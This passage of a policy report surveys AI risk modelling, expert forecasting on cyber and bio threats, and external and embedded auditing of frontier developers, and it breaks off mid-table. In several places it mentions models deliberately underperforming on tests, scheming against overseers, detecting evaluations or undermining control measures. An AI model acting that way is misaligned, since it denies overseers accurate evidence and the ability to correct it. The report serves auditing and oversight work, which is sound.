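They first combined standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios, then narrowed these down based on past incidents, plausibility, and where AI would help attackers most. They modeled each chosen scenario using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They counted attackers separately from attempts because AI may both draw in new criminals and let existing ones work faster.

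The third step is to estimate what the risk would be without AI, using incident records, case studies and expert advice. Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

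In the fourth step, the modellers pick a benchmark relevant to each part of the scenario and rank its tasks by difficulty. Experts then estimate what a given level of performance would mean in the real world. For example, they might estimate the chance that a criminal group would complete one stage of an attack using a model that solves a certain coding task more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The modellers join the estimates into a curve from benchmark performance to probability, which they can use to estimate the risk from a new model without consulting the experts again.

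For every question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between them. They first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm each time. The resulting spread of outcomes supports statements such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars". A developer or regulator can compare such an estimate directly with a risk tolerance.

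A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, and barely changed when the researchers swapped one benchmark for a similar one. This agreement shows that the procedure is stable, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method and breaks down the increase in harm by cause, such as attacks becoming more effective or more numerous.

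An auditor should examine the benchmark results especially closely. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperformed, every scenario that uses those results will understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect this source of error to matter more than any other number in their models. Adding more scenarios won't reduce it, because they all rely on the same tests.

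### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of steps gives the wrong answer if the steps share a cause and the calculation ignores it. In an invented example, an attack has two steps. A fifth of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed at each step 10 per cent of the time. Across all attackers, the average success rate at each step is 26 per cent, and 26 per cent of 26 per cent is about 7 per cent. But most attackers who get through the first step are skilled, so they will probably get through the second too. Calculating each group separately gives 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 17 per cent. The simple multiplication understates the risk by a factor of two and a half, and with three steps the factor would be about eight.

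A Bayesian network avoids this mistake. It is a diagram in which points stand for events or conditions, such as the attacker's skill, and arrows show which of them influence others. Each point has probabilities that depend on the points with arrows leading into it. If an attack needs every one of several steps, the network multiplies their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. If any one of several independent routes is enough, it multiplies the probabilities that each route fails and subtracts the result from one. Two routes with success rates of 20 and 30 per cent give the attack a 44 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.8 × 0.7).

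A network can also take in new evidence. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, learning that an attacker has completed the first step raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 20 to 69 per cent, and the probability that they will complete the second step from 26 to 65 per cent.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to set thresholds. They find that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little evidence behind them. In their method, analysts break a description of a threat down into measurable variables. Benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations supply the probabilities, and the network combines them into a risk estimate that analysts can update as evidence comes in. The paper illustrates the method with phishing, in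 which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. The method produces a set of indicators to watch rather than one definitive threshold. Jackson and colleagues want those indicators to be numerical, even if uncertain, so that a developer can tell when it is approaching a threshold.

However, a network represents only the dependencies its builders include. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but for simplicity they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, even though easier attacks should tempt more people to try. In the worked calculation, if doubling the added chance of success also doubled the number of attempts, the harm would quadruple. They also leave out the optional term for unlisted routes to success, which in effect gives those routes a probability of zero.

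### Who chooses the tolerance

Even a good risk model's output means little until someone decides how much harm is too much. Touzet and colleagues outline an approach in which regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset tolerances before certifying a system for release. Touzet and colleagues leave the level of those tolerances to democratic deliberation.

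Under this arrangement, the developer in the worked calculation could no longer choose $500 million over $50 million, but it could still get the same result by estimating ten attempts a year instead of 100. Its model could then add five points and still meet the stricter tolerance. The auditors would therefore have to examine the factual estimates closely, particularly any that bring the result just under the limit.

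Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists on such arrangements in the autumn of 2024. They invited 379 experts, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving them to governments alone (−0.42).

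Respondents were much less sure that thresholds should be quantitative. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share of neutral answers for any statement. Opinions also differed by sector on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, as they do in the worked calculation. Respondents outside the private sector tended to agree (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral on average (−0.08). Company staff may know better how hard the conversion is, or they may dislike a rule that would constrain them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in private companies.

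The experts also rated nine ways to justify a threshold. They gave the most support to basing capability thresholds on threat models and the least to basing risk thresholds on people's preferences. This is a problem for anyone who wants society to decide how much risk to tolerate, because a threat model can't settle that value judgement.

Alongside the survey, the OECD held a public consultation with 45 participants. Some favoured thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, while one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Neither the survey nor the consultation included a question about how much risk people would accept, so neither provides the missing figure.

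Asking the public directly would be worthwhile but difficult. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that even assessors have trouble telling very small probabilities apart, and if people's answers changed with the wording of the question, they would be a weak basis for a limit. Without an official tolerance, an auditor can still report the tolerance at which the verdict changes. In the worked example, a model that adds one point passes at any tolerance of $100 million or more and fails at any lower tolerance.

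### What experts expect, and how often they are wrong

The factual inputs come largely from expert judgement, especially in biology, where there have been very few attacks to count. The most extensive evidence on such judgements is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various advances in AI would change that chance.

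| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4 per cent |

A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent means at least 1,200 more expected deaths in that year. Safeguards were estimated to remove about nine-tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI, but a developer can't take credit for all of that reduction. The package combined closed models and protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, with a legal duty on suppliers of genetic material to check their customers and orders. In a risk model, an auditor should count only the reduction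 from measures the developer controls, unless the screening laws are in force.

The study also tested the experts' accuracy. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the median forecast would have been at least five years late.

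A later study found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of those with AI would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 per cent, against 16 per cent for the superforecasters. The differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant either, but the results give no evidence that laboratory expertise improved the forecasts.

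Together, the studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. The second mistake is important for risk models because modellers rely on experts to estimate how much real-world help a given test score implies. However, the trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't measure how much current models help.

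The condition that raised the median expert's estimate to 1.5 per cent had already been met by the time of the later study. Yet the median forecaster in that study put the chance of a comparable outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, the same as the earlier estimate with no condition attached. This doesn't prove inconsistency, because the panels differed and the later question also covered outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. But what people say they would think if something happened may be a poor guide to what they will think when it does. Any threshold built on conditional forecasts has this weakness, and the way to check is to question the same experts again after the condition is met.

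When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results of the trial, their median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 didn't change their estimate. They may have been stubborn, but their answer could also be reasonable, since novices in a laboratory are only one of the ways an epidemic could start, and the question included accidents. The forecasters did consider such trials relevant, as their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk, so an auditor should distrust a model that assumes the two rise in proportion.

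### How much the numbers can support

Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later study, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. If estimates of the added chance of success in the worked calculation varied as much, from 0.05 to 10 percentage points, the expected harm would range from $5 million to $1 billion a year. A developer could report a precise median, but the evidence wouldn't show whether its model was above or below a $50 million limit.

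Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands partly because they accept that another team might not reproduce their estimates exactly. They aim only for the right order of magnitude. Reporting a band is more honest than giving a precise figure, but two nearly identical estimates can still fall in different bands.

Some conclusions hold even when the estimate of total harm is very uncertain. If filters stop 50 per cent of attempts instead of 90 per cent, expected harm is five times as high, regardless of the number of attempts or the damage from each. Risk models are therefore more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards, or for finding which unknown contributes most to the uncertainty, than for certifying that a system is safe.

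Quantitative models can also miss scenarios. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks resembling past ones. They defend this choice on the grounds that they look only twelve months ahead, and entirely new kinds of attack will probably account for a small part of the risk in that period. But attacks can change considerably within a year. Jackson and colleagues describe how, in early 2025, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations. By November, investigators had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

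Modellers can allow for the scenarios they have left out. If they think a scenario accounts for a quarter of all the harm in its category, they can give it a quarter of the tolerance. In the worked calculation, that would be $12.5 million, and the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 percentage points. But estimating the scenario's share of the harm means guessing about scenarios that nobody has examined.

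Rare disasters are also a problem, because an average treats very different dangers as equal. The $50 million a year in the worked calculation is equivalent to one successful billion-dollar attack every 20 years. A one in 100,000 chance each year of a $5 trillion catastrophe has the same expected cost, but few people would find the two equally acceptable. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the total where a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they advise modelling those events separately. All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain outcomes. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands how the finished models work.

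These are serious weaknesses, and the Frontier Model Forum has good reason to say that nobody can estimate AI risk reliably. Modellers such as Campos and colleagues reply that a company that leaves out the numbers still accepts some amount of risk. In the worked calculation, if a model just below a threshold set in words adds five percentage points, the company has accepted $500 million of expected harm a year, even if nobody there has calculated it. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often rest on undocumented assumptions, so nobody can verify their safety claims. Murray and colleagues add that a forecast of a "significant" increase is very hard to prove wrong, unlike a forecast of a tenfold increase.

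They have made at least one such forecast. One of their models predicts that when AI systems reach near-perfect scores on BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, each criminal group of a certain type will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks, enough for security firms to notice. If the firms see no such rise, the model needs revision. There are fewer opportunities to test models of biological risk this way, since no one can wait for a series of epidemics. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that a confident answer about AI's effect on biological risk requires both a sound theory behind the threat model and a robust way to test it. Expert surveys supply numbers for the theory without testing it.

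The modellers' reply assumes that a company has a consistent tolerance for harm that an outsider can work out. A company that has never calculated its expected harm may accept $500 million of it from one kind of attack and refuse $5 million from another, without anyone having decided to.

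## Methods of external audit and the access they need

Risk models depend on facts that only the developer has, such as how often its filters fail, and the developer decides how much of that evidence an auditor gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

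The table matches the five main methods to the four questions an audit can ask, which concern thresholds, compliance, evidence and follow-up.

| Method | What the auditor works with | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party model testing | A model, sometimes without safeguards or with its reasoning visible | Whether the evidence about abilities and safeguards is true |
| Compliance review | Policies, dated records, staff | Whether the developer followed its framework and acted on its findings |
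| Review of a risk report | The full or nearly full report, plus answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and to some extent whether the thresholds make sense |
| Security audit | Networks, access controls, logs | Whether the model's files are as well protected as the framework requires |
| Embedded evaluation | Internal systems, models in training, staff | Potentially all four questions, within the agreed scope |

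### Testing the model

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the testers receive. For GPT-5, testers examined how well the model worked alone on long tasks, whether it schemed against its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory planning and hacking. Groups working on biology and hacking tested the model with and without its safeguards, so they could tell whether it was unable to answer or refusing to.

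OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5, biologists wrote their own scenarios, worked through them with a version that never refuses requests, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This produces richer evidence than a question set, but the novice scores are still experts' guesses, and the virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial described above were inaccurate.

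Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to find out whether criminals could bring them up to its High threshold. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The reviewers could find flaws in the experiment, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run it as described.

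OpenAI reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and testers need its approval to publish. The contract excerpts it has released list the outputs of unreleased models, testers' work based on them, and the terms of the contract itself as confidential. A tester who found something alarming before a release would therefore need written permission to tell the public. One excerpt exempts research results obtained from the version that OpenAI later makes generally available, which helps, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release it.

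OpenAI defines third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similarly narrow view in its 2025 report on the subject, treating outside assessment mainly as a supplement to the developer's own work. This view has practical reasons behind it, since testing dangerous abilities takes rare skills and each additional tester gains access to hazardous material. But it also lets the developer choose which claims are checked.

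Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. A model can cause harm without ever being released, and a good test of one component can give a misleading picture of the whole. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites a recent incident in support, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version of the model, which is the version outsiders usually test, so their tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

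### Reviewing compliance

A compliance review looks at the company's conduct. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) worked out a design for one at the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Their design asks six questions:

- Who conducts the review?
- What information can the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer assess compliance?
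- What does the company disclose to outsiders?
- How do the findings affect development and release?
- When do reviews take place?

For each question, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. On the question about information, for example, a minimalist reviewer might read only the documents the company hands over. A more ambitious one might also interview staff, and a comprehensive review might let the reviewer search internal systems for records nobody had volunteered. Disclosure could range from stating only that a review took place to publishing a nearly complete report. A company can choose different approaches for different questions, so the public might learn almost nothing from even a very thorough review.

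If a framework requires a biological test before staff may use any new model, the reviewer can compare the date of each test with the date staff got access. But if the company supplies the list of models, this check will miss any model left off it. The reviewer should therefore build a second list from another source, such as records of the computing power used for training, and ask about any large training run that doesn't match a model on the first list.

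Where a framework uses a vague word such as "sufficient", the reviewer should publish the interpretation it used along with the verdict. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also acknowledge that reviews can create security risks, cost money and damage the company's reputation. The risk to reputation is part of the purpose, since a review that could never embarrass the company would put little pressure on it.

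### Reviewing a risk report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In the 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. This exchange probably makes the final report more accurate, but it can hide how much was wrong with the first draft. To address this, METR described the process in an appendix.

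The non-public material given to external reviewers can be fairly modest. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check. In an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also saw the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

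METR has also written its own risk report instead of reviewing a developer's. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved what it could disclose. It intends to repeat this periodically, whether or not a model release is near. That schedule suits risks from internal use, which can arise months before a release.

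### Auditing security

A security audit assesses whether someone could steal a model or tamper with it. Brundage and colleagues count information security as one of four areas an audit should cover, along with deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditor examines who can access the model's weights, whether the company would notice someone copying them, and whether former employees still have working accounts. Hired specialists called penetration testers may also try to break in.

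Auditors can measure a company's security against a published scale. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes five security levels based on the attackers a company should be able to withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. Security auditors usually publish very little because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would mainly help thieves. The public may learn only which standard the company met and when.

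The other safeguards depend on this audit, although it can't establish whether a model is dangerous. In the worked calculation above, filters stopped 90 per cent of attempts to get harmful help. A thief running a stolen copy would face no filters, so the same number of attempts would cause ten times as much expected harm.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a model scores low on questions about laboratory virology, and its developer concludes that it is below the biological threshold. An auditor with query access, who can send the model prompts and read its answers, can repeat the test, add new questions and look for prompts that produce better answers. With a version that has no safeguards, the auditor can also check whether the low score is just the result of refusals. But the auditor may not be able to tell from the answers whether the model doesn't know them or is deliberately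 getting them wrong.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, can show signs that the model is deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI gave some testers access to these traces because the signs might not be visible anywhere else. An auditor who finds a model planning to fail has strong evidence that its score is misleading. A trace without such a plan is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because models don't always write down what drives their answers.

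Access to the weights allows more direct experiments. The auditor can train the model on virology problems and see how quickly its score rises. If a little training brings a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already, or was close enough that an attacker with a stolen copy could add it. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity for signs that it detects the test. The auditor can do all of this on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy away.

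Internal documents can show, for example, that the developer tested ten versions of the model and published the lowest result, or that the version it tested was not the one it released. They also record what the company did after the tests, which testing cannot reveal. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect especially sensitive records, such as showing them on site to only part of the audit team or having an AI system summarise them.

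Staff can explain what the documents leave out. An engineer might remember that colleagues thought the test was too easy, or that a manager decided against running a harder one. But interviews are the easiest evidence for a company to dispute. In its current work at OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but a worried engineer's true account may also go unpublished.

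### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict after seeing very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can rule out | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company | Problems visible in that system, if the company's information is accurate | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
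| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Some false or incomplete statements, but not a serious deception | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted across the relevant systems, processes and risks | More of the ways a company could mislead an auditor, but not all of them | Not yet feasible |
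| AAL-4 | Verifies the company's claims even if the company is trying to deceive | Any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A reassuring AAL-1 report proves little about a company with a strong reason to mislead its auditor. Until someone makes AAL-4 work, every audit of an AI developer depends partly on the developer's honesty.

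Audits also go out of date. A developer may change its filters a week after an auditor tests them, leaving a verdict on a system that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically if any of those conditions stops being met. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

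### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators come closest to that continuous review. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

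On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

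Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information.

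Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts how METR's staff assessed the pace of AI research inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR published its estimate a week after the work ended, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The right to publish a conclusion is valuable, but readers who can't see the best evidence for it have to trust METR's judgement.

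On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots on different subjects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

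Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected internal tests and a large number of records from earlier runs. They can ask for more, and will publish what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

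OpenAI approves the individual staff members, can request redactions, and doesn't allow Transluce to publish results about internal-only models. This last condition removes much of the public benefit of embedding, because outsiders have no other way to test internal models. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so company executives won't be the only people to read them.

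Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will investigate, but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from its original pledge. That seems fair given the terms so far, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

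Other developers have mostly just promised audits. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a White House accord that includes independent audits but isn't legally binding. On 3 December, the government's AI task force and company leaders set a deadline of the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

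### Can the evaluators be independent?

People who work inside a company may come to share its outlook. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

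Disclosure helps readers judge such ties, but it doesn't remove them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and standard contracts that stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo has also secured a useful protection, under which OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. These measures don't resolve Gyges's point about authority, because as long as access is voluntary, an evaluator who wants to return next year has a reason to avoid a serious dispute with the developer.

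*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, written when METR had more limited access, stressed that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An evaluator's presence at a developer could still reassure the public more than its work justifies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly on each, an approach it is piloting at OpenAI. One claim in the pilot is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their overseers, which is specific enough for Apollo to disprove if it is false.

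Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report could therefore harm both business relationships. Anthropic itself thinks a shared fund or government should pay for the evaluation, and says it is paying directly because neither source of funding exists yet. Until one does, the evaluator depends on the company it evaluates. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this concern is justified.

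OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says that payment never depends on the results. Those terms don't directly reward favorable findings, but a tester may still hope for another contract. Goodfire's independence is especially questionable. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

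Evaluators can refuse payment from developers only if they have other funding. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which makes it easier to refuse developers' money. Smaller organisations may not have that choice, and an evaluator that relies on donors has to satisfy them instead. A shared fund would work better if developers had to contribute and could not choose their auditors.

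There are also too few qualified auditors. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to examine one question. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting organisations with different skills work in joint teams. Accenture can hire faster than a nonprofit can, but it will take time to learn how evaluations go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's goals. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests allow people outside the audit team to catch its mistakes.

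Developers also worry about leaks. Anthropic explains that some safety information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. METR has had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's equipment, and companies already trust financial auditors and penetration testers with their secrets. But developers can also use security as an excuse to refuse access or reject a critical evaluator. When a developer turns down a request on security grounds, the evaluator should at least be able to publish the refusal, as Transluce can.

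### Internal audit

A developer can also set up an internal audit team, whose employees check other departments and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. The September accord calls for "robust internal controls" alongside independent audits, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

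Internal auditors can see confidential material without a new contract, work all year, and check six months later whether engineers made a promised repair. They also know where the company keeps its records. But their employer can fire or ignore them, and the public doesn't normally read their reports.

An external auditor can use the internal team's work, as METR did when it read a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The auditor should repeat a sample of the team's checks, chosen without the company's help. It is also useful to compare the team's original reports with what the board received, because this can show whether a serious warning was dropped, which no test of a model would reveal.

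## What the public record shows about frameworks and company responses

Anyone can compare what a company publishes with its rivals' documents, earlier versions of the same documents, and the company's response when an outsider finds a problem. Researchers need no contract to do this, so the developer can't limit the scope of their work or redact their conclusions. But they see only what the company chose to disclose, and few outsiders will ever compare an internal auditor's report with what the board received.

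### Scoring the frameworks

In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading safety frameworks on seven criteria, each marked from A to F, but they did not apply it to any company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, object that a broad criterion such as robustness does not specify which practices would satisfy it. They instead scored twelve companies on 65 narrower criteria and published all 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

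The criteria come from the proposal by Campos and colleagues described earlier, which draws on nuclear power and aviation. The two papers share some authors. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, what safeguards it promises, and how it governs itself. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept in each domain, which it can do by describing a scenario. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company that writes that it "may consider" a step scores lower than one that promises to take it. One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

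The median company scored 18 per cent overall, and the lowest, Cohere, scored 8. The table shows the top five. Its last column is a simple average of the first three areas.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Total | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
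| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 23 |

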